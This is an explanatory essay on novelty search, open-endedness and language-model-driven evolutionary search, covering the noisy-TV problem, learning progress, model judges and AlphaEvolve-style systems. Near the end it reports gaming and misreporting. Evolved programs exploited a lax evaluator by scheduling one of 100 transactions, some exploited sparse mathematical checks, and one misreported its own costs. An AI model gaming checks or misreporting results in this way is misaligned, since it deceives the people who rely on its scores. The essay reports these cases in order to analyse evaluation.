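A measure of novelty has to handle television static, which is always new but never interesting, before anyone can trust it with harder cases. Two random black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 dots differ in about 200 of their 400 dots. A novelty search that compared pictures dot by dot would therefore place each new screen of static about 200 dots away from everything in its archive, and the millionth screen would score as well as the tenth. A crescent that has shifted slightly to the left might differ from its parent in only 20 dots, so the search would drop the crescent and breed from the static.

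Lehman and Stanley's mazes mostly hid this problem until they took away the outer walls.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into static by a different route. Many of their agents have a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for going where this model is wrong. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the reward as

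$$r_t=\lVert\theta_t(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the current situation, $a_t$ is the action, $\theta_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's prediction, and $s_{t+1}$ is what actually happens. In an orderly world this works well. The agent visits an unfamiliar corner, the model learns to predict it, the reward there dries up, and the agent moves on. But if the corner contains a television showing static, the model never learns to predict the next screen, so the reward never dries up and the agent stays.

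*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment that put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent, which was rewarded for observations its model predicted poorly, an action that changed the channel. Even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the next observation, a measure of how unpredictable it is, so the agent seeks out the most random thing it can find. The same problem can occur in a world with no randomness if the model is too simple or the agent observes only part of that world.

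One way to filter out noise is to measure prediction error only on features that the agent can affect or that can affect the agent, as *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) does. In the paper's example, leaves moving in a breeze are hard to predict but don't matter to the agent, so the method ignores them. The method fails when the agent holds the remote control of a noisy TV, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, because the agent can then affect the static.

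### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the agent when its error shrinks. Suppose a robot can visit a dark corner, a toy that squeaks when pressed in the right place, and a screen of static. The numbers here are made up:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corner, error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
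| Toy, error | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Static, error | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Dark corner, drop in error | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy, drop in error | – | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Static, drop in error | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot can press a toy, watch static on a screen, or look into a dark corner. If it is rewarded for prediction error, it presses the toy once, finds that the static now gives a reward of 7 and the toy only 4, and never leaves the screen. If it is rewarded for the drop in error, which researchers call *learning progress*, it gets nothing from the static or the dark corner. It keeps pressing the toy until there is little left to learn, and then gets more reward by looking for something else.

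Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extended the idea from prediction to compression. An observer stores everything it has seen in as few bits as it can manage, and its reward is the number of bits it saves when it finds a better way of storing the same data. For example, a long table of the positions of falling apples shrinks a great deal once the observer knows Newton's law of gravity. A dark room takes almost no bits from the start, and static never compresses, so neither offers any saving. In symbols, if $B$ is how compressible some data $D$ is to observer $O$ at time $t$, then the *interestingness* of the data is

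$$I(D,O(t))\sim\frac{\partial B(D,O(t))}{\partial t}.$$

Interest is therefore temporary and depends on the observer. The law of gravity interested Newton's readers but is dull to a physicist who has used it for years. Schmidhuber believes the same principle explains art, music and jokes, but the experiments with robots and simulated agents test only the narrower claim that learning progress is a good guide to exploration.

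In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) described Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a robot controller that rewards learning progress. It groups similar situations and measures progress within each group. If it simply compared the robot's latest prediction error with the previous one, the robot could earn a reward without learning anything, just by moving from unpredictable static to a predictable dark corner. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tested the controller on a real robot, whose activities became more complex over time although nobody had given it a sequence to follow.

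### Measuring progress is harder than it looks

With real static, the robot's error varies around 7. If it is 7.3 on one screen and 6.9 on the next, the robot appears to have learned something, and only an average over many visits shows that it hasn't. Bhaskara and Wang tested how much this matters on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white dots, which an agent can learn, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After the agent had taken 35,000 steps, they measured success by how well its model predicted the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

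| What the agent gets a reward for | Final error on the learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it has seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicts a value halfway between black and white for every dot has an error of $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5\approx 7.07$, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the half it could have learned. More surprisingly, rewarding learning progress worked worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in comparing a single error before training with a single error after it. A second cause may be that both errors come from the same observation. A model that has just trained on one screen of static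 will usually fit that screen a little better, which counts as progress even though it won't help with the next screen.

Their own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain on each cell after learning ends. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. In the robot example, the reward for static would be $7-7=0$, and the reward for the toy would be nearly its full error until the robot had mastered it. The critic's estimate is easier to learn than the world model's predictions because it covers only how hard a cell is to predict, not what the cell shows. After 400 steps, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent moving at random.

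The same experiment shows that a reward can succeed or fail depending on its input. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another, whose connection strengths are random and fixed, and treats a poor copy as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The final error was 2.22 when Bhaskara and Wang gave it the agent's position on the grid, but 6.84 when they gave it the pattern of dots, where every random screen looked unfamiliar.

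The grid is a toy problem, and an unusually easy one for random movement, because nothing stops an agent from drifting into the learnable half. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a related method in richer settings. Their method compares the current error with an average of earlier errors, which a second network estimates. In a version of MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, their agent explored 76.5% of the possible states without noise and 67.0% with it. A rival that measures disagreement among several world models fell from 91.2% to 61.0%, and another fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Rewarding progress therefore led to less exploration than these two rivals achieved without noise, but more with it. In a three-room maze, the same agent reached more places than any rival when one wall showed flickering pixels, though another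 method did slightly better without them.

These results support using carefully measured learning progress to filter out noise, but they don't show that it measures what is worth learning. The patterns in Bhaskara and Wang's learnable half were also arbitrary. An agent could learn them because they stayed the same, much as a person could memorise a photograph of static. A supply of such patterns would keep an agent that seeks learning progress busy until it ran out of memory.

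### A definition with an observer in it

Learning progress scores one moment at a time. Whether a process keeps supplying such moments is a further question, which Hughes and colleagues address with a formal definition of open-endedness. A system produces a stream of artefacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which might be pictures, scientific papers or trained agents. An observer who has seen the artefacts up to time $t$ predicts the one that will appear at a later time $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ is a number that measures how wrong the prediction turns out to be, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over any randomness in the artefacts. The stream is *novel* if

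$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In other words, freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artefact, and there is always an even later one that is harder to predict. The stream is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that seeing more of the past always makes a given artefact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if its stream is both novel and learnable.

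Television static isn't novel in this sense, because every screen comes from the same distribution. An observer whose knowledge stops at time $t$ expects the same loss when predicting any later screen. Hughes and colleagues add that the stream is learnable at first, while the observer is still working out that the dots are random. They also consider a television that keeps switching to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch may bring novelty, but the stream isn't learnable, because knowing the earlier kinds of noise doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

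Suppose a program publishes one position from noughts and crosses every day. There are at most $3^9=19{,}683$ ways to fill the board. If the observer makes one fixed guess about all future positions, the loss can take at most 19,683 different values, so it can't keep rising forever. The stream eventually stops being novel, whatever order the program uses. Go is finite too, with $3^{361}$ ways to fill its board, but no human observer would ever see every position. For AlphaGo, Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of the program during training as the artefacts. A strong player can study earlier versions and win more often, yet later versions still beat that player.

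An archive can keep growing and still fail the definition, as an archive of static does. POET's archive of terrains meets it as long as POET keeps finding new ones. Each terrain is a small change to an earlier one, so recent terrains help predict the next. But the changes add up, which makes much later terrains hard to predict.

The same reasoning admits something worthless, though. Let an archive record a number that goes up or down by 1 each day on the toss of a coin. The best forecast is the latest number in the archive, and its expected squared error is the number of days between the forecast and the event:

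$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]=T-t.$$

Accumulated noise can meet a definition of open-endedness that requires a stream to be both novel and learnable. An example is a running total that changes each day by an independent random step with mean zero and variance 1. On day 10, the expected squared error of the best forecast is 2 for day 12 and 10 for day 20, so the stream is novel because later values are harder to predict. Waiting until day 15 to forecast day 20 reduces the error to 5, so the stream is also learnable because a longer history improves the forecast. Both conditions hold for every observation day $t$ and later forecast day $T$. Fresh static fails the definition because its past values don't help predict later ones.

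Hughes and colleagues could reply that they leave interestingness to the observer's choice of loss. Someone who doesn't care about the number would choose a loss that ignores it. They require only that the observer fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system, since otherwise an observer could ignore the artefacts and find interest in things it had made up. The reply is fair, but it makes the definition only as good as somebody's choice of loss, just as the results of novelty search were only as good as somebody's choice of features.

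Artificial life researchers had a partial answer to drift in the 1990s. Mark Bedau and colleagues' *activity statistics* give each component of an evolving system, such as a gene, a counter that goes up for as long as the component survives. The researchers also run a shadow copy of the system with the same births and deaths but random selection. Components with much higher counts than anything in the shadow copy have presumably survived because they are useful. The shadow copy serves the same purpose as the random control in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, and a number driven by coin tosses would fail the test. But the method needs a population whose parts persist and compete, and Hughes and colleagues set such measures aside as largely specific to biological evolution. The method also doesn't capture interest very well. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that Geb passed the test for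 unbounded evolution, but Geb was one of the simulated worlds that disappointed Stanley and his colleagues.

### Who is watching, and for how long

The same stream can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. An oracle who knew the perfect way to play Go, and who judged AlphaGo's versions by how they fared against perfect play, would never find any of them novel. For an average player, the stream stops being open-ended once the program's moves become too strange to learn from, while an expert can still follow them.

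Whether something looks open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading Wikipedia in order of difficulty. The articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier ones help with later ones, until the reader starts to forget. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, gets less help from past reading when they reach the article on the chain rule. Even a large fixed collection can therefore look open-ended to a person with limited memory for a while, and then stop looking that way.

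To allow for this, Hughes and colleagues give the observer a time horizon $\tau$ and call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to that time. AdA, the agent trained on billions of task variants, has a horizon of roughly a month. This limit is sensible because no finite record could settle whether a system meets the unlimited definition. Even if the last hundred artefacts brought no surprise, the next one still could, so observation can never show that a stream has stopped being novel. Learnability, by contrast, is too easy to refute, since one artefact that became slightly harder to predict after more observation would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that only requires the probability of such a reversal to stay below some small number $\delta$.

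They also restate the definition in terms of compression. A stream is novel if later artefacts need more bits to encode, given what the observer knew at time $t$, and learnable if a longer history reduces the bits needed for any given artefact. This is close to Schmidhuber's account, but his measure gives an agent something to pursue now, while theirs describes a whole history.

Anyone who applies the definition has to find an observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people or a language model to judge the artefacts, or training a model to predict them as they arrive. If the system uses the judgements to guide its search, they call the judge a *proxy observer*, because it stands in for the people who will eventually look at the results.

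### Asking a model what is interesting

Language models are trained on so much human writing that their judgements may reflect what people find interesting, without anyone having to write a formula for it. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues used this idea in OMNI, short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". OMNI trains an agent on many tasks and uses learning progress to find those that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and prompts it to predict which of the others would be interesting to learn next.

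In a simplified game similar to Minecraft, agents trained with OMNI learned more than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. Learning progress was not enough by itself because the task list contained many near-repeats, which an agent could make progress on without gaining a useful new skill. The test was also favourable to a language model, because the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were dull, and it takes little judgement to see that collecting wood twice is much like collecting it once.

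OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, removes the fixed list. A language model writes new tasks as computer code, including the environment and the reward. A further query compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. The system produced a wider variety of tasks than versions that lacked the archive or the check for interestingness. One measure was a variant of ANNECS, which counts the new problems that some agent later solves. The variant counted only tasks that a model had judged interesting, so it favors systems that select tasks for a model's approval.

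ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced the same year, searches for interesting simulated worlds using a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The model turns each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers, and pictures of similar things get similar lists. One version of the search favours worlds whose frames keep moving away from all earlier frames in this space. This is a form of novelty search, with the model supplying the descriptor. This descriptor ought to handle plain static well, because two screens of static differ in half their dots but would get nearly the same lists. When Kumar and colleagues compared individual pixels instead, the worlds they found looked clearly less varied to a human eye.

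There was already reason to doubt that a trained network can reliably evaluate what an evolutionary search produces, because a search that runs long enough against a fixed evaluator tends to find cases the evaluator gets wrong. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who also built the Innovation Engines, evolved pictures that a classifier labelled as familiar objects with near certainty but that people saw as static or abstract patterns.

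### Picbreeder without its visitors

Earle and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of models as judges of pictures. They rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models doing everything the site's visitors did. They kept the networks that generate the pictures, the way those networks mutate and the 15 pictures per generation, so that the main difference would be whether people or models made the choices.

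Each session begins with 100 pictures from the archive. Equal numbers are chosen for high ratings, for high ratings among recent pictures, for popularity as a parent, for recency, and at random. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks one to branch from or asks for a fresh start. It then selects parents for 20 generations and publishes one picture with a title. Each session uses a new copy of the model with no knowledge of earlier sessions, and other copies rate the published pictures from 1 to 5. A run has 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues repeated each setting with six random seeds. With full memory, producing an archive as large as the human one would cost about $10,000 in fees.

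Unlike the original visitors, the models also had a goal. They were instructed to evolve pictures that resemble familiar real-world objects. This is less specific than asking for a particular skull, but it means the experiment doesn't quite test what models do when left to their own preferences.

Earle and colleagues measured the archives in several ways. *Semantic recall* is how well the pictures match a list of 1,824 names of ordinary objects. *Coverage* is how widely the pictures spread out. To calculate it, a program picks 100 pictures that are as different from one another as possible and finds how large spheres around them must be to contain the whole archive. *Visual coverage* compares the pictures directly, while *semantic coverage* compares one-sentence captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

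| Who chooses | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Model, memory of 10 earlier turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model, memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
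| Model, 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| Model, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

By default, the model sees the current and previous generations. The resulting archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same forms, especially foxes and fishbones. Replacing a quarter of the model's choices with random ones made the archives more varied without making the objects harder to recognise, but more randomness than that blurred the pictures. Since some random choices improved the archives, the model's own judgement must have been narrowing the search.

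Without memory of earlier turns, the model published the same picture again and again. It repeated itself much less when it could see one earlier turn, but ten made things worse, and several runs filled up with nearly photographic views of soda cans from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that seeing a long record of its own choices makes a model more likely to repeat them. Variety recovered with the whole session in memory, but in that setting the instructions also asked the model to explain how its picture differed from the archive, so the added memory may not have caused the recovery.

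Another language model wrote the personas, up to 1,000 one-sentence character traits, and each session began with one of them. With only ten personas, the models divided the archive among themselves. A model whose persona was searching for the dry red of terracotta published a long series of almost identical red swatches. With 1,000 personas, a model seldom found a picture in its sample that suited its persona, so it had to start from one made for a different persona, and the archives became much more varied.

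The setting with 1,000 personas had the highest semantic coverage, at 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730. The difference means little by itself, because the standard error over the six seeds is 0.013 and human Picbreeder happened only once. But between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the many-persona archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret, and such patterns hardly appeared in the other settings.

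This may be because the score counts different captions as different meanings, and the captioning model can describe a pattern that looks like nothing in particular differently each time. In an archive of 2,000 pictures, 10% to 20% is 200 to 400, more than enough to supply all 100 of the pictures that anchor the spheres. The same captioning model also selected the pictures, so a mistake it made about an image during selection can recur during scoring. Earle and colleagues call the patterns something like adversarial attacks, inputs that exploit a network's mistakes, and propose captioning each picture several times. If the captions for one picture vary as much as the captions for different pictures, the variety comes from the captions.

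Choosing everything at random gave a semantic coverage of 0.692, almost the same as the default model's 0.696. Semantic coverage is therefore not a good measure of meaningful novelty, since it hardly separates a vision-language model from random choice and scores archives full of unreadable patterns as high as people's. Still, the personas shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because they also raised visual coverage from 0.614 to 0.665 while semantic recall held steady. Visual coverage doesn't depend on captions, although unusual textures could raise it too.

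The models seem better at recognising a good picture than at moving on from it. They branched from the same favourites far more often than people did. Early on, when they could decide when to publish, they published minor variations in quick succession. They also took smaller steps. One of their lineages reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, whereas people had reached theirs from a frog. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than its predecessor and kept returning to mushrooms, so greater general ability didn't bring better taste. The tests cover only a few models, mostly from one company, and most settings changed one thing at a time, so a combination of personas, some randomness and a different judge might do better.

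One of the smaller Gemini models did breed a skull, so its network could be compared with those Kumar and colleagues had examined. When Earle and colleagues changed the network's connection strengths one at a time, the picture usually changed smoothly and still looked like a skull, unlike the copy trained by gradient descent. But no single connection opened the mouth or closed an eye. No person had selected any of the skull's ancestors, so some of the order in Picbreeder's networks may come from the way NEAT grows them rather than from human taste. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single skull, cruder than the original, and it doesn't explain where the original's control over the mouth and eyes came from.

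## Language models as the source of new variants

In the rebuilt Picbreeder, random mutation made the pictures and a model chose among them. In systems such as AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model instead writes the candidates, usually computer programs, and ordinary code scores them.

Random mutation works for Picbreeder's small networks because a network with one changed connection still draws a picture, but a program with one character changed at random will most likely not run. A language model has learned from a great deal of code, so in one step it can rename a variable everywhere it occurs, or replace a crude procedure with a better one. Even its first attempts often work. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for 8,000 programs on each of two geometry problems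 without showing it any earlier solution. About three-quarters of the programs were valid on one problem and a fifth on the other.

The drawback of using a language model is that it tends to write the kinds of program that were most common in its training data. *DEI* describes how the kinds of program a model fails to produce become permanent gaps in the archive. Random mutation is wasteful, but it lacks this bias and could reach any program given unlimited time.

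Searching among programs also changes which solutions are easy to find. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of joining as many pairs of 50 points as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. There are $2^{1225}$ ways to join the points, and a search that adds or removes one line at a time tends to get stuck on irregular local optima. The best solution, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines and a regular structure that a short program can generate. Most of the irregular local optima may have no short program, in which case a search among programs would seldom find them.

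### One turn of the loop

With the 26 circles in a square as the example, one cycle of an AlphaEvolve-type system goes like this:

1. Sample parents. The archive holds earlier programs with their scores. The system picks one to change and a few others as inspiration. It favours high scores but doesn't always take the best.
2. Build the prompt. The system puts together a description of the task, the chosen programs, their scores and any advice from the user.
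3. Generate a program. The language model returns either a set of edits or a complete new file. It might keep the parent's starting layout, for example, but replace the part that adjusts the radii.
4. Evaluate. A script runs the program within a time limit, checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, and adds up the radii.
5. Store. The program and its score go into the archive. If the archive has cells, as in MAP-Elites, the program competes only with the occupant of its cell.

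The language model does not change during the search. What is learned is in the archive, and reaches the model only through the prompt.

For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that searches for an answer within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, rather than one that writes down an answer directly. A single slow call to the language model then leads to a search through millions of candidates that takes little compute. Each new program starts from the best construction found so far and is scored on how much it improves that construction. Programs that search broadly tend to score best early on, while those that make fine adjustments do better later.

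This arrangement is less divergent than the archive makes it look, because the many search programs in the archive all work on one construction. A worse construction that might lead to a better one is not explored further.

### From FunSearch to 67 problems

Joel Lehman, who had proposed novelty search with Stanley, was among the first to use a language model as the variation operator, in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the following year, applied the idea to open mathematical problems. It evolves one function of up to 10 or 20 lines. To keep the programs varied, it divides them among separately evolving populations, called islands, and now and then empties the weaker islands and refills them from the stronger ones. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest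 set of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It needed millions of samples from small models, and larger models did not improve the results.

AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines, gives the model much more context than FunSearch does, and needs only thousands of samples. Unlike FunSearch, it does better with stronger models. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best previous method was 56 years old and took 49.

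AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so outside researchers mostly study open systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to need fewer samples. It balances quality and variety when it picks parents, rejects new programs that nearly copy old ones, and learns which of several language models to call. Its run on the circle-packing problem took 150 generations and cost about $12.

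Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both failures and successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

Many of the improvements were small. One problem uses points whose three coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, and asks for the smallest set that contains a line in every direction. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

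$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points. When $p$ is 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. Mathematicians already knew the first two terms, so the gain is only in what comes after them.

On a related problem, AlphaEvolve found something more like a stepping stone, and people saw how to use it. AlphaEvolve built a promising set out of complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and arrived at a better construction than AlphaEvolve's or any published before.

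Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works best when the score is smooth enough to improve gradually, and sometimes struggles when it isn't. They also found that it does well on results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to work out, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new idea. If the varied archive did much to get around deceptive scores, a smooth score would probably matter less.

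They also compared a cheap language model with an expensive one. In one test problem, the goal is to find a non-negative function of area 1 whose convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its output cost about a thirtieth as much per token (a word or a piece of one), so it beat the published result for a few dollars. On the harder problem of the complicated surfaces, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

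Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also called a cheap one occasionally. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap model's ideas are worse on average but different, which adds variety. This would support divergence, but they give no figures for it. Gideoni and colleagues saw no clear saving from ShinkaEvolve's occasional use of cheaper models.

### How the problem is put

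How a problem is stated often matters more than anything in the search loop. AlphaEvolve lowered one bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem, which lowered every method's bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Each candidate is a weighted sum of fixed curves, and they allowed eight curves instead of the usual four and rescaled them to keep rounding errors small.

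Another experiment deliberately made a circle-packing problem worse by capping each circle's radius at 0.1. ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods compared with it all stopped at 2.514, well short of the usual 2.636. The cap had removed the better packings from the search space, so even a better search method couldn't have found them.

The scoring rule is part of the problem statement too. One of the 67 problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of touching pairs, gives a climber no guidance because it stays the same while two cylinders move closer together. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead. This replaced flat ground, like that in the nine-position line, with a slope, and the search became faster and more successful.

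Hints in the prompt can matter just as much. On a two-dimensional version of the surfaces problem, AlphaEvolve first found only sets of size $q^2-O(q\log q)$, where $q$ is the number of values a coordinate can take. The researchers then told it that $q^2-q^{3/2}+O(q\log q)$ was possible, without saying how. It immediately found constructions close to that size and eventually reached it. Naming a target helped here, which counts somewhat against the middle claim, although mathematicians had already reached that target.

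Such effects make comparisons between systems easy to get wrong. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its own expert prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The expert prompt made both simple methods slightly worse, so it seems to have been fitted to ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes.

### Whether the divergent parts earn their cost

When Gideoni and colleagues gave every method the same plain prompt and budget, ShinkaEvolve had little advantage. Their simplest baseline, which samples programs from the model independently and keeps the best one, beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. The sequential baseline, which builds on randomly chosen earlier programs, won on four, tied on two and lost on three.

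The sequential baseline ignores scores when it picks parents, as did the random control in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments. That control seldom solved the hard maze, but the sequential baseline, which uses a language model to make the changes, is competitive with ShinkaEvolve. This suggests that the variation operator now provides much of the guidance that used to come from the survival rule.

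Results were similar on other kinds of task. On ten hard problems of the scheduling and routing type, where each method could write 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, the sequential baseline beat a specialised system called AIDE on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. Neither baseline does well on every task. In the search for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both reached 438, which was better than ShinkaEvolve's 402 but well below the 593 that AlphaEvolve had reached with more expert knowledge and probably a much larger budget.

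Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evolution or Illusion?* that a single run per problem is weak evidence. They ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX (which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents), on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations each, far more runs than usual. One task, the Heilbronn problem, is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve scored higher on the average single run, with 0.0304 to EvoX's 0.0296, but EvoX scored higher on the best of 40 runs, with 0.0352 to 0.0350. Papers in this field often rank systems by margins this small.

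The best way to divide a fixed number of programs among runs also varied. On a task that assigns work to servers, with a limit of 800 programs, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Restarting from scratch is another way to get variety, and it needs no archive.

The highest score in the study came from a program that hardly did anything. The task was to put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes them as quickly as possible, and the score was

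$$\frac{10^6}{1+\text{total time}}.$$

The evaluator checked that the schedule didn't repeat a transaction, but not that it included them all. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. Its total time was 46, which gives a score of 21,277. The best program that scheduled everything took 227 and scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program dropped only about 45 transactions, from one of its three test workloads.

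A search that keeps high-scoring programs also spreads exploits that raise the score. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same trick. Wider searching makes it more likely that some run will find a gap in the evaluator, so improving the search also requires improving the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues had the same problem in mathematics, where programs exploited checks that tested a condition only at selected points.

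The ranking on another task may also be unreliable. On a task that involved sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last on a single run but first over 40 runs. Oved and colleagues later reran the winning programs and found that EvoX's best one had reported its own costs incorrectly.

That later study also measured how many tokens an archive uses. Researchers usually compare two methods on the same number of programs, but a prompt that includes earlier programs is long, and it gets longer as the programs grow. On average, each new program took about 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets roughly six times as many attempts.

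The table compares the best score from evolution with the best from independent sampling at equal cost, after the researchers removed the exploits. A value of 1.05 means evolution did 5% better. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
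| Sending data between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| Assigning work to servers | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task. The exception was Heilbronn, where improving a good program kept producing gains. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash the average advantage was 30%, so the gain depends on the model as well as the task. The comparison ended when the independent samples ran out. By then evolution was still improving but sampling had almost stopped, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution.

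All these results come from testing the loop as a whole. Building on earlier programs could help even if keeping a varied set of them doesn't. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a method that builds on earlier programs without keeping a varied set.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested such a method in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. It keeps only the best program found so far. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as well. This is the hill climber from the nine-position line, with a language model generating the steps.

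On the circle-packing problem, Hill Sampling reached 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It also narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, in which the goal is to keep the overlap between a function and shifted copies of its complement as small as possible. Each run took at most 12 hours, using open models that fit on eight processors.

On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues then added the missing components one at a time. They kept several of the best programs instead of one, mixed in random earlier programs, mixed in the programs least similar to those already chosen, and split the search into 64 subpopulations. None of these changes helped, and all lowered the average result.

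This is the most direct evidence that the divergent parts may not be worth having, but it comes from one problem, which took fewer rounds than the other two studied. Nobody has shown that this problem is deceptive. If the score leads fairly directly to the optimum, keeping an archive should waste effort, just as MAP-Elites is slower than a simple hill climber at maximizing the number of ones in a bit string.

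### Reasoning like a scientist instead

Another way to avoid blind variation is to have the model reason about its experiments. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that must write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each change, then compare the prediction with the result. When it gets stuck, a second agent receives a randomly chosen assumption to question and an idea from an unrelated discipline, such as architecture. This second agent performs a kind of divergent search, since its purpose is to move the work in a new direction.

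The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The system wrote a program that distinguished real binding sites from shuffled DNA better than the standard tool. The program scored 0.842 and the standard tool scored 0.803, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program also ran 11 times faster.

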